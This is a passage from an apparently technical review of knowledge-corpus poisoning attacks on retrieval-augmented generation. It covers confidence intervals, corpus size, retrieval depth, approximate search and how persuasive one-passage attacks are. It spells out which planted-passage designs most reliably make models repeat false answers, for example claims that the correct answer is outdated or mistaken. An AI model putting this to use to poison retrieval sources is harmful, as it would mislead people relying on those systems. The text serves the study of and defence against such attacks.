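Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.97 and n = 100, the interval is (0.989 ± 0.039) / 1.038, or about 92% to 99%, as given earlier.

The interval is wider for rates near 50%. A count of 60 out of 100 gives an interval of about 50% to 69%, so a difference of a few points between two attacks or models may be chance. Using more questions narrows the interval. Korn's 83.0%, from 921 questions, has an interval of 80.6% to 85.3%. But sampling error cannot explain the gap between 60 and 35 in Dahal and Xiong's results, because both counts come from the same 100 replies.

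The Wilson formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Dahal and Xiong planted passages for ten questions at a time in the same corpus, so their questions are not fully independent. A passage written for one question can turn up in the context for another, so one unusually good or bad passage may affect several results. To allow for this when comparing defences, Dahal and Xiong calculated intervals by resampling whole groups of ten questions.

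Suppose results within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, so 100 questions provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. The confidence interval around a 97% success rate then widens to about 88% to 99%. The real correlation in a corpus of millions of passages is probably smaller, since Zou and colleagues found that planted passages reached the context for only 0.3% of questions they didn't target.

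*ToxicRAG*'s Natural Questions test used a small index of only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones. The attacker planted just one passage per question, yet planted passages made up an average of 47% of each five-passage context, or more than two passages. Most of the additional planted passages must have been written for other questions. They don't support the target answer, but they take places that genuine evidence might have filled, so the test does not cleanly measure the effect of one planted passage.

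TrustRAG's lead over KeywordAgg holds under grouped resampling. Among Natural Questions queries where the judge gave a definite verdict on both defences, attacks succeeded 14.3 percentage points less often against TrustRAG than against KeywordAgg, with an interval of 3.9 to 24.3 points. Substring matching put KeywordAgg ahead instead, but only by four points, which could easily be chance. The judge's ranking is therefore better supported.

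Comparing rates from different papers is harder still, because the questions, denominators and scoring rules may all differ. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions based on attack success rates rest on such mismatched comparisons. They mainly discuss jailbreaking, where users try to get around a model's safety rules, but the same problem applies to poisoned passages. It can also arise within one paper. *ToxicRAG* compares five attacks without guaranteeing that all of them were tested on the same 100 questions, so an attack that leads by a few points may only have been given easier questions.

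## Why the number needed does not grow with the corpus

Zou and colleagues found that five planted passages per question were enough whether the corpus held 2.7 million passages or 8.8 million. This is because only passages that match the target question at least as well can keep a planted passage out of the search results, and a corpus can grow by millions of passages without adding any of these.

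### Counting competitors

Suppose a planted passage has a similarity score of s for the target question, and C genuine passages score higher. The planted passage ranks in place C + 1, so the system retrieves it if C is less than k. If the attacker plants N passages with about the same score, the genuine passages take the first C places and the planted ones can fill the rest:

planted passages in the context = min(N, k − C) if C < k, and 0 otherwise

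The size of the corpus isn't in this formula. It can matter only by changing C, which equals the number of genuine passages, n, multiplied by the share of them that score above s, p:

C = n × p

If someone adds text on unrelated subjects, n rises, p falls and C stays the same. If the corpus grows evenly across all subjects, p stays the same and C grows in proportion to n. For the question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, one fan site with a page on each of Sauron's battles might add dozens of competitors.

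If two genuine passages outrank the planted one in the Natural Questions corpus of 2.7 million passages, the planted passage ranks third and is included in a context of five. If the corpus grows to 21 million passages and the 18.3 million new ones are all about other topics, the planted passage still ranks third. But if the corpus grows evenly across topics, about sixteen passages outrank the planted one, 7.8 times as many as before. The planted passage then ranks 17th, and the model never receives it.

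If 16 other passages score higher than a planted one, planting more with the same score would not help. A hundred of them would take places 17 to 116, all outside the context. As competition increases, the attacker needs a passage that fits the question better. Extra passages help only if their scores vary enough for one of them to rank higher.

The example is also harsher than what many planted passages would face, because some have no competitors at all in the smaller corpus. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, worked out how likely it is that at least one irrelevant passage outranks the right one. If each of n passages does so independently with probability p, the chance is

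1 − (1 − p)^n

The same formula applies to a planted passage. If p is one in ten million, the chance that at least one genuine passage outranks the planted one is 24% in a corpus of 2.7 million passages and 88% in a corpus of 21 million. But the attacker only needs the planted passage to be among the k passages placed in the context. With k = 5, it has about a 94% chance of ranking in the top five in the larger corpus, under the same assumptions.

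How low p is depends on how closely the genuine passages fit the question, and often the fit is loose. Their writers were describing a subject, while the attacker writes for that particular question. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024) gives this gap between questions and the genuine documents retrieved for them as one reason its attacks worked.

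### Tests on corpora of different sizes

Zou and colleagues ran the largest test of the five-passage attack on the 21-million-passage split of Wikipedia that Karpukhin and colleagues had used. They reused the target questions from their three datasets, again with five planted passages per question and k = 5. The attacker knew nothing about the retriever.

| Source of the questions | Size of original corpus | ASR, original corpus | ASR, 21 million | Planted share of context, original corpus | Planted share of context, 21 million |
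|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 94% | 89% | 95% |

With 100 questions per dataset, none of the changes in success rate is large enough to rule out chance. The mix of planted and genuine passages in the context is more informative. On Natural Questions, genuine passages filled 4% of the context with the smaller corpus and 5% with the larger one. If the number of competing passages had grown in proportion to the corpus, by a factor of 7.8, genuine passages would have filled roughly 30%. Most of the added text evidently did not compete for these questions.

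This comparison does not isolate the effect of corpus size, though. The 21-million corpus is a different collection that splits articles differently, so one article may supply many more passages than before, and passage length may differ. For the MS-MARCO questions, the corpus also changed from web pages to an encyclopedia. The attack did slightly better on these questions in the new corpus, which is more than twice as large, probably because the original came from Bing results and contained more text that closely matched what people had typed into Bing.

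In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) varied the corpus size more systematically, from 100,000 to 21 million passages, and tried to keep the ratio of questions to relevant passages about the same. This attacker had the retriever's parameters and planted one passage for each of 3,452 Natural Questions queries. GPT-4 judged whether each reply endorsed the target answer.

| Corpus size | Planted passage in top 10 | ASR |
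|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

When the corpus grew 210-fold, the attack lost a little under a third of its success, with the budget still at one passage per question. The rates for the two largest corpora come from 1,500 of the questions and are accurate to within about 2.5 points, so the decline is too large to be measurement error. It is also far smaller than it would be if planted passages already had competitors and those competitors multiplied in proportion to the corpus. As the corpus grew 58-fold, from 361,000 to 21 million passages, a planted passage with one genuine passage above it would have ended up with about 58 above it and dropped out of the top ten. The share of planted passages in the top ten fell by only about ten points.

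Success fell faster than retrieval did. Qian suggests that genuine passages may weaken the planted one's influence even when the system retrieves it. The gap may also arise because the model's standard context held five passages, while the retrieval figures cover the top ten. A planted passage that slipped from fourth place to eighth would still count as retrieved but would no longer be in the model's context.

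Unrelated text can also lower a passage's rank. Reimers and Gurevych tested this by filling an index with random strings of letters and counting how often one of them outranked the passage that answered the question. With their best retriever, this happened for 2.12% of queries when the index held 100,000 random strings and for 7.03% when it held 100 million. Keyword search never ranked a random string above the answer. A neural encoder assigns a vector to every text, even gibberish, and some of those vectors happen to land near a question's vector. Still, adding a thousand times as many random strings raised the share of affected queries by only about five percentage points.

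Real text had a much larger effect. The same researchers started with an index of the 7,433 passages that answered their MS-MARCO queries and added random passages from the same corpus. They scored each query 1 if the right passage came first, 1/2 if it came second and so on, and 0 if it ranked below tenth. The average score fell from 0.91 with 10,000 passages to 0.29 with 8.8 million. Part of that drop is an artefact, because some of the added passages also answered the question but were not labelled as correct. The right passages also weren't written to rank highly, so a planted passage should fall less in the ranking. But the experiment shows why the kind of text added to a corpus matters more than the amount.

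*ToxicRAG* tested HotpotQA corpora of 1,000 to 100,000 documents with one planted document per question. Its attack's success varied less with corpus size than that of an earlier one-document attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Each result comes from a single run, and the corpora were too small to show much about corpora of millions. Every corpus combined the documents relevant to the target questions with a random sample of other documents. The largest was about 2% of the full HotpotQA corpus, so a subject with 50 close competitors in the full corpus would have about one in a random sample of that size. The planted documents therefore faced less competition than they would in the full corpus.

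The same pattern appears outside question answering. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) studied a system that retrieves protein records from a corpus of 712,248. As the researchers removed genuine records, the system retrieved planted ones more often. They attribute the corpus's resistance to its many near-duplicate records, which set a high similarity threshold that a planted record must beat.

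Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found a similar near-constant budget for poisoned training data. The mechanism differs because training has no top k from which clean documents could exclude poisoned ones. The poisoned documents have to change the model's parameters, and the researchers suspect that this takes a certain number of successive training updates on poisoned text.

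### Where the cost does rise

The number of planted passages needed is constant per question, so an attacker who targets more questions needs more passages. The attacker can rarely reuse passages across unrelated questions, because the system rarely retrieves a passage planted for one when it answers another.

Questions about a single topic overlap more, but they also make the retrieval condition harder to meet. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave attackers 40 or 60 documents per topic and tested the documents on 5,000 questions the attackers had not seen. They counted retrieval as successful if at least one planted document was among the top results. With documents made using Zou and colleagues' method, retrieval always succeeded for the questions the documents were written for. For unseen questions on the same topic, it succeeded 90.8% of the time in a corpus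 of 10,000 documents and 9.6% of the time in one of 100,000. With a budget of 40 documents per topic, the retrieval success rate of Topic-FlipRAG, an attack designed to cover whole topics, fell from 93.7% in a corpus of 10,000 documents to 9.2% in one of 500,000.

This is a much steeper decline than Zou and colleagues saw when they reworded their target questions. A reworded question still asks for the same fact, but two questions about the same medical condition may ask for different things, and a document planted for one then fits the other only loosely. As the corpus grows, more genuine documents fit the second question better than the planted one does.

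Chen and colleagues then designed an attack for unseen questions, using documents that covered the different things people might ask about a topic. They wanted the system to recommend a chosen product or measure based on a false claim, so the success rates aren't directly comparable with those for changing a single fact. These are the results on Wikipedia with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and k = 5.

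| Corpus size | Retrieval, 40 documents | ASR, 40 documents | Retrieval, 60 documents | ASR, 60 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 88.7% | 41.3% | 89.6% | 42.7% |
| 1 million | 78.1% | 32.8% | 79.4% | 34.4% |
| 2 million | 72.5% | 29.5% | 74.0% | 31.3% |

Planting more documents recovers very little of what the attack loses as the corpus grows. With 40 planted documents, retrieval falls by 5.6 points when the corpus grows from one million to two million documents, and planting 20 more raises it by 1.5. When the researchers deleted a random half of the 40, retrieval at two million was still 60.8%. The first 20 planted documents account for most of the retrieval, and returns diminish quickly after that.

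In a corpus of two million documents, 40 planted documents changed the answers to about 1,475 of 5,000 questions on an average topic. That success rate of about 30% is lower than the 90% or more for single questions, but the same 40 documents affect many questions at once. Targeting the 5,000 questions separately with five passages each would take 25,000 passages, and the attacker would have to know all the questions in advance.

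An attack can be harder when its subject is heavily covered, whatever the size of the corpus. Any genuine passage that fits the question well enough takes up a place among the retrieved results, even if it doesn't contain the correct answer. Chen and colleagues repeated their test on three specialised collections, which they expected to contain more genuine documents close to the target topics. With 40 planted documents per topic, the share of questions for which the system retrieved at least one was as follows.

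| Collection | 500,000 documents | 2 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed (medical abstracts) | 71.4% | 48.0% |
| SEC-EDGAR (US company filings) | 59.1% | 49.3% |
| EPA-HERO (environmental health texts) | 98.6% | 93.1% |

As the collection grew, the attack's retrieval fell by a third on PubMed but hardly at all on EPA-HERO, where the attack did better than on Wikipedia. A specialised collection is therefore not necessarily safer. EPA-HERO may have had few documents that resembled the household and public safety questions in the test. However, each collection was used for different topics, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of text density from that of topic difficulty.

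The way a system searches its corpus can also affect retrieval. The competitor count assumes that the system compares the question with every passage, which is slow in a large corpus. Many systems instead use an approximate index such as HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each passage's vector to some of its neighbours. A search starts at one point and follows the links toward vectors closer to the question, so the system compares the question only with the passages it reaches. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 500,000 documents, an exact search took 70.5 milliseconds and an HNSW search took 0.7 milliseconds.

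With such an index, the search may never reach a planted passage that scores high enough for the top k. On the questions Topic-FlipRAG's documents were built for, retrieval was 8.6 points lower with HNSW than with exact search at 500,000 documents and 17.4 points lower at one million.

Gaps that large are unlikely to be typical of approximate search. *ANN Search* (2026) reports that HNSW usually finds nearly all the passages an exact search would return. Both results can be true if the planted documents were unusually hard to reach, since an average over ordinary passages barely reflects a few odd ones. An approximate search can also miss genuine passages, which would leave more room for planted ones.

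Retrieval also depends on how many candidates HNSW considers before it returns its results, which an operator can increase at some loss of speed. With 60 planted documents among two million, Chen and colleagues' attack had a retrieval rate of 68.5% when the search kept 16 candidates, 73.8% with 128 and 74.1% with 256. The attack compensates for a narrow search by including a few documents that overlap in content with the others, so a search that reaches one planted document tends to find more. With 40 planted documents and the narrowest search, these overlapping documents raised retrieval by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 under exact search.

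## Success by number of planted passages and by retrieval depth

The attacker chooses the number of planted passages (N), and the operator chooses the retrieval depth (k). Changing either can greatly affect an attack's success, while adding millions of passages to the corpus can have little effect. Dahal and Xiong tested both N and k on HotpotQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. At k = 5, the target answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies with one planted passage and in 96 with five. At k = 10, it appeared in 59 with one planted passage and in 78 with five.

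### How N and k enter the success rate

Let m be the number of planted passages that reach the context for a target question. It cannot exceed either N or k. The attack success rate is then

ASR = Σ P(m) × P(success | m, k), summed over m = 0, 1, …, min(N, k)

P(m) is the share of target questions for which exactly m planted passages reach the context. P(success | m, k) is the share of those questions for which the system gives the target answer. When m is 0, P(success | m, k) is the clean base rate.

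Planting more passages of the same quality changes only P(m), making high values of m more likely. Retrieving more passages changes both terms. A larger k helps the attacker by including planted passages that would otherwise have ranked too low. It also fills the other k − m places with genuine passages, which usually makes the attack less likely to succeed.

Zou and colleagues' main result on Natural Questions provides a check on the formula. With N and k both 5, each context contained an average of 4.8 planted passages. Suppose 80 of the 100 contexts had five and the other 20 had four. When the researchers filled contexts by hand, the attack succeeded on 100% of questions with five planted passages and 90% with four. The formula gives 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 90% = 98%, close to the measured 97%.

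### Planting more passages

Zou and colleagues varied the number of planted passages (N) while keeping the number of retrieved passages (k) at 5. Success rose until N reached 5 and then levelled off, because a context of five passages has no room for a sixth planted one. The plateau depends on k, since success kept rising beyond N = 5 when they set k to 50.

One of their retrieval scores can give the wrong impression here. The F1 score combines precision (m/k) and recall (m/N), and works out as

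F1 = 2m / (N + k)

If the system retrieves every planted passage it has room for, this score peaks at N = k and falls as N grows further, even though the attack works just as well. With one planted passage and k = 5, the score cannot exceed 2/6, or 0.33, even if the system retrieves the planted passage every time.

Dahal and Xiong tested three models with one planted passage and with five, again with k = 5. Each figure is the number of replies out of 100 that contained the target answer.

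| Model | Dataset | None planted | One planted | Five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA | 17 | 60 | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 2 | 64 | 92 |
| Mistral 7B | HotpotQA | 19 | 80 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 5 | 72 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | HotpotQA | 8 | 57 | 95 |

In every row, the first planted passage added more successes than the next four combined. With Llama 3 on Natural Questions, the first added 62 and the other four added 28, an average of seven each. An attacker who can plant only one passage still gets most of the benefit, but near-certain success requires several.

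The language-model judge's counts for Llama 3 also rose, from 35 to 77 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 59 on Natural Questions, so substring matching doesn't explain the increase. The increase also persisted when Dahal and Xiong changed the retriever's settings. With the same length limit for planted and genuine passages, the HotpotQA count rose from 66 to 95. When they also changed the similarity measure, it rose from 63 to 97.

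A successful attack rarely needs more than one of its five passages. For each successful attack, Dahal and Xiong asked the model again with only one planted passage at a time. In all 96 of Llama 3's HotpotQA successes, and in 91 of the 92 on Natural Questions, at least one planted passage produced the target answer without the other four. The extra passages probably help by keeping genuine passages out of the context and by giving the attacker five chances to write a persuasive one.

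Comparisons between one and five passages are safest within a single paper. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* planted one of Zou and colleagues' passages per question and reported success rates of 52% to 83% across four GPT models and three datasets. GPT-4o gave the target answer on 52% of Natural Questions targets there, but on 33% in *DenialRAG*, which also planted one such passage and used k = 5. The two papers used different questions and scoring rules, and their retrievers may have differed too. The 19-point gap between them is more than half the gain from one to five passages in some rows of the table above.

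Even an exact copy of a planted passage can help an attacker. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 configurations of a RAG system on 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. In some configurations, the system searched two copies of the same database. Adding a clean second copy lowered attack success by 4.4 percentage points on average. Poisoning that copy too raised it by 6.2 points, a net increase of only 1.8 over a single poisoned database. Doubling both the planted and the genuine text therefore made little difference, as one would expect if the two compete for a fixed number of places among the retrieved passages.

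Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* that the attacker usually has to choose N without knowing k. The success rate stays level once N exceeds k, but the extra passages make the attack easier to notice. Their detector looks for influential words that recur across several retrieved passages, so it is less sensitive to an attacker who plants only one or two.

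### Deeper retrieval against five passages

With N fixed at 5, Zou and colleagues found that success stayed high for every k up to 5 and then declined as k grew. Recall was close to 1 at these greater depths, so nearly all the planted passages were still in the context. The decline must therefore come from the second term of the formula, meaning that the same planted passages changed the model's answer less often when genuine ones accompanied them.

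Success declines more slowly than the planted share of the context. At k = 50, five planted passages make up about 10% of the context, yet the attack succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions, or 43% when the attacker knew the retriever's parameters. With 100 questions, a measured 41% is compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 51%. The planted passages probably account for most of the 41%, even allowing for the clean base rate.

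An attacker would need 50 passages per question to fill a context of 50, or 500 for ten questions. Writing them would be easy, but getting 50 edits into a corpus unnoticed would be much harder. Greater retrieval depth therefore makes displacement harder, though it doesn't stop the attack.

Dahal and Xiong tested two retrieval depths and kept everything else the same, so their results separate the effects of N and k more clearly. These are the HotpotQA counts for Llama 3 8B.

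| Planted passages | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| One | 60 | 59 |
| Five | 96 | 78 |

Increasing the retrieval depth from five passages to ten reduced the five-passage attack's successes by 18 and the one-passage attack's by only one. At k = 5, the five planted passages had filled every context, so the deeper search gave the model its first genuine passages. With one planted passage, the model already had four genuine ones, and five more made almost no difference. The first few genuine passages seem to provide most of the protection against an attack.

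The content of those passages also matters. HotpotQA lists the passages needed to answer each question, and Dahal and Xiong counted how many of these were in the context with one planted passage at k = 5.

| Supporting passages in the context | Questions | Target answer appeared |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 10 (48%) |
| Some | 57 | 31 (54%) |
| None | 22 | 19 (86%) |

The attack succeeded far more often when the context had none of the supporting passages, even though it still contained four genuine passages. The groups are small, and questions whose evidence is hard to retrieve may also be easier to attack for other reasons. Still, the pattern suggests that retrieving more passages protects a system mainly when the added passages support the correct answer. If the two passages that answer a question already rank in the top five, the next five may not help.

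A lower attack success rate also doesn't mean that the system recovered the right answer. With five planted passages, 18 fewer attacks succeeded when k was doubled, but the number of replies that exactly matched the correct answer rose only from one to three. Without an attack, 19 replies matched at k = 10. Exact match is strict, so the true recovery may be larger.

### Deeper retrieval against one passage

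Some attacks that plant only one passage barely weaken as the retrieval depth k grows. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports similar success rates from k = 5 to k = 30 on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. At k = 5, its two attacks succeeded on 92% to 97% of questions in those datasets with GPT-4o mini. At k = 30, the planted passage makes up about 3% of the context.

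*DenialRAG* (August 2026) tested retrieval depths from 1 to 20 on Natural Questions. The researchers always put the planted passage in the context and filled the other places with genuine passages. They used only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack.

| Passages in context | ASR, Mistral 7B | ASR, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 86% |
| 3 | 87% | 90% |
| 5 | 89% | 88% |
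| 10 | 93% | 86% |
| 20 | 93% | 83% |

Mistral's rate stayed between 87% and 93% and was highest at the two greatest depths. Llama's was lowest at k = 20, at 83%, but with 100 questions the true rate could plausibly be between about 74% and 89%, so the drop may be chance. At k = 1, the model read only the planted passage, so genuine passages cannot have caused the attack's failures on 13% or 14% of questions.

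The researchers placed the passage in the context themselves, so P(m = 1) is 100% and the table measures only how persuasive the passage is once it is there. This placement probably makes little difference for k = 5 and above. In the paper's main test, where the retriever had to find the passage, the rates at k = 5 were also 89% and 88%. Any passage retrieved in the top five is also retrieved at larger k.

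These passages dispute the correct answer as well as asserting the false one, which may be why extra genuine passages weaken them so little. But in Dahal and Xiong's test, a plain false claim's success rate also barely fell between k = 5 and k = 10, though it started much lower, at 60 successes out of 100. One reason for the small drop may be that a one-passage attack doesn't rely on crowding out genuine passages, since four of the five passages are already genuine at k = 5.

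How planted passages are written can matter more than how many there are. Five plain passages succeeded on 41% of questions at k = 50, while one passage written to dispute the correct answer did about as well at k = 30 as at k = 5. The comparison is rough because the tests used different models, datasets and retrieval depths.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also tested the attacks with extra passages that clearly support the correct answer. For each target question, the researchers added five such passages, written by GPT-4o mini, to the corpus and raised k from 5 to 10. Each attack still had one planted passage.

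| Dataset | Plain false claim | Passage that disputes the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% → 14% | 97% → 80% |
| HotpotQA | 83% → 1% | 98% → 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 69% → 17% | 92% → 72% |

The test changed both the depth and the evidence, but depth alone had little effect on one-passage attacks elsewhere, so the added evidence probably caused most of the fall. On HotpotQA, the plain attack almost never succeeded after the change, while the stronger attack kept about three-quarters of its success. An operator couldn't use added evidence as a general defence without knowing in advance which questions an attacker will target and what the correct answers are.

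This also helps explain why simply retrieving more passages has a weaker effect. The same researchers had GPT-4o mini check the top five passages retrieved without an attack for 50 Natural Questions queries. For most queries, fewer than three of the five supported the correct answer. Lower-ranked passages are less similar to the question, so they probably support the correct answer even less often.

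### Position within the context

A system usually gives the model passages in order of rank, so a high-ranking planted passage is also among the first the model reads. If models focused most on the start of the context, that early position would account for some of an attack's success. *DenialRAG* tested this by putting the planted passage in each position of a five-passage context. Success was 93% to 95% with Mistral 7B and 89% to 93% with Llama 3.1 8B, with no steady rise or fall from first position to last.

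Mistral's rates differed more between tests than between positions. All five are at least four points above the 89% in the depth test, although both tests used five-passage contexts and the same planted passages. The paper does not explain the gap. The results rule out a large position effect in short contexts, but a planted passage in the middle of 50 passages might still have less influence than one at the start.

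### When greater depth helps the attacker

The tests above mostly used planted passages that already ranked near the top. For a passage that ranks lower, deeper retrieval can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Suppose an attacker plants one passage and seven genuine passages outrank it. At k = 5, the retriever leaves it out of the context. At k = 10, it is eighth in the context and may change the answer.

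With one planted passage, and ignoring the clean base rate, overall success is again the retrieval rate times the success rate after retrieval. As k grows, the retrieval rate rises or stays the same, while the success rate after retrieval usually falls or stays about level. If the retrieval rate rises from 60% to 80% and the success rate after retrieval falls from 60% to 54%, overall success rises from 36% to about 43%, so the deeper search helps the attacker. The retrieval rate has almost no room to rise if it is already 98%, as it was for the one-passage attacks on Natural Questions in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

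Pereira and colleagues found evidence of both effects at depths of 2, 3 and 5. The share of questions for which a planted passage reached the context was 4.2 percentage points higher at k = 3 than at k = 2, and 9.2 points higher at k = 5. Depth had a smaller effect on attack success. This effect was not among the five largest they list, so on average it must have been no more than 4.4 points in either direction. Success did not rise by as much as the share of contexts with a planted passage, which fits with genuine passages weakening the planted passage's influence.

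Those averages combine systems with very different results. Greater depth often raised attack success with the weaker retrievers, particularly BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The interaction between dataset, retriever and depth was among the strongest in the study. Raising the depth from k = 2 to k = 5 also lowered the refusal rate by 5.4 points. A system that refuses less often can give more correct answers and more of the attacker's answers.

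An operator therefore needs to know how highly the planted passages rank to tell whether a larger k will help. A larger k should help most against an attacker who has filled the context with plain false claims, but it may do harm if the planted passages rank just below the current cutoff.

### The cost of reading more

Zou and colleagues point out that deeper retrieval takes a lot of computation because the model must process a much longer context for every question. With 100-word passages, raising k from 5 to 50 increases the context from about 500 words to 5,000. In a standard language model, much of the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. But the number of comparisons between each word and the earlier ones grows with the square of the length, so ten times as much text requires about 100 times as many comparisons. An exact search takes hardly any more computation,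 since it scores every passage whatever the value of k.

Current models can read far more than 5,000 words at once, so an operator could set k much higher than 50. Pereira and colleagues suggest that a model's vulnerability may depend on how much text it can take in, but they leave that question to future work. Their tests stop at five passages, and the largest contexts in the other tests had 20, 30 and 50. These results are weak evidence about a system that gives its model several hundred passages, because even a well-written planted passage would be a tiny part of the text.

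## Attacks with a single planted passage

When a system retrieves five passages, a single planted passage has to rank in the top five, and the model then reads it alongside four genuine ones. One-passage attacks therefore test whether a model will repeat a falsehood when most of its context is genuine, which attacks with five planted passages do not test. In the papers that introduced them, the best one-passage attacks succeed on more than 90% of questions, but other researchers often get much lower rates when they rerun them.

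A one-passage attack also fails if the retriever misses that passage, whereas an attacker who plants five passages can still supply most of the context if the retriever misses one or two.

### The five-passage attack cut to one

The natural baseline is the attack from *PoisonedRAG*, limited to one passage per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports this test on the three full corpora, with k = 5 and a language model as judge. The attacker knew nothing about the retriever.

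| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 67% | 61% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 77% | 57% |
| *Planted passage retrieved* | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The retriever found the passage almost every time, so nearly all the attack's failures happened when the model read it. Giving the attacker the retriever's parameters lowered success in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, probably because retrieval had almost no room to improve and tuning the passage for the retriever made the text less convincing.

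The smaller budget also changes which kind of attack works best. With five passages, Zou and colleagues found that false claims worked much better than planted instructions telling the model what to answer. With one passage, instructions succeeded on 67% to 85% of Natural Questions targets, compared with 52% to 69% for false claims, even though the retriever found the instructions less often (90% against 99%). Unlike instructions, false claims seem to depend on repetition.

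This baseline gave a much lower rate for GPT-4o on Natural Questions in *DenialRAG*. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) also ran it. All three papers used 100 questions per dataset, k = 5 and a version of the Contriever retriever. Here are their results for GPT-4o.

| Rerun by | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | 52% | 67% | 61% |
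| *One Shot Dominance* | 44% | 54% | 25% |
| *DenialRAG* | 33% | 44% | 25% |

On MS-MARCO, the same attack on the same model succeeded on 61% of questions in one paper and 25% in the other two. Scoring explains part of the gap, since the first paper used a judge and the others used substring matching. For the first paper's GPT-4o mini replies on MS-MARCO, substring matching gave a success rate of 58% and the judge gave 69%. *DenialRAG* also kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, and those answers are probably harder to corrupt. Each paper generated its own planted passages, and some sets may have been better written.

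### Disputing the correct answer

A planted passage that only states a false claim leaves the model with two competing answers. In several newer attacks, the passage also gives a reason to distrust the correct answer.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (April 2025, revised January 2026) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack whose planted passage presents the correct answer as outdated. In one version the passage follows a fixed pattern, and in the other a language model rewrites it as more natural prose. Across both versions and the four GPT models, the attack succeeded on 85% to 97% of Natural Questions targets, 84% to 98% on HotpotQA and 85% to 96% on MS-MARCO. The improvement over the paper's baseline is well supported because both attacks used the same models and judge. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, success rose from 69% for the baseline to as much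 as 97% for CorruptRAG, although the retriever found CorruptRAG's passages no more often than the baseline's.

The attacker has to know the correct answer to dispute it. The researchers point out that the attacker could get it by asking the system the question beforehand. For factual questions like these, the attacker could also look it up, so this requirement makes the attack little harder.

*DenialRAG* tests a planted passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer, says it is a mistake and offers an explanation for the mistake. When the researchers removed the denial and left only the false claim, the attack's average success rate across four models dropped by 20.5 percentage points on Natural Questions, 12.6 on HotpotQA and 18.2 on MS-MARCO. By contrast, in Zou and colleagues' tests, a passage that happened to mention the correct answer, "acetate", led GPT-3.5 to give that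 answer instead of the false one.

How well the denial works depends heavily on the model. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 89% of the time with Mistral 7B, 55% with GPT-4o and 44% with GPT-5.5. The paper covers five one-passage attacks on eight models, so it is the best available comparison. The table gives average success over the three datasets, measured by substring matching. The cheaper models are Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, and the stronger ones are GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash.

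| Attack | Four cheaper models | Four stronger models | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claim | 55% | 43% | 54% | 41% |
| AuthChain (cites authorities) | 74% | 49% | 63% | 38% |
| Planted instruction | 78% | 58% | 94% | 55% |
| CorruptRAG (answer is outdated) | 77% | 65% | 84% | 79% |
| *DenialRAG* (answer is a mistake) | 84% | 53% | 69% | 40% |

Every attack did worse on the stronger models, but none stopped working. Against GPT-5.5, the denial did no better than a plain false claim, while CorruptRAG still succeeded on 79% of questions. The researchers suggest that a model can use what it learned in training to check a claim that an answer was always wrong, but can't as easily check a claim that the facts have changed since its training. That makes sense, because operators use retrieval partly to supply facts newer than the model's training data.

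It can't be the whole explanation, because CorruptRAG succeeded on only 46% of questions with GPT-4o, an older and weaker model than GPT-5.5. Substring matching may also inflate the GPT-5.5 figure if the model tends to mention the planted claim while rejecting it. The paper doesn't report a second scoring method that would settle this.

*ToxicRAG* combines the two approaches. Its passage describes invented events that supposedly changed the accepted answer and attributes the new answer to several institutions. The attacker doesn't need to supply the correct answer, because a language model provides one. With four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of targets on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO. Like the Natural Questions corpus described earlier, the HotpotQA and MS-MARCO corpora were small samples, with 200 and 9,139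 genuine passages.

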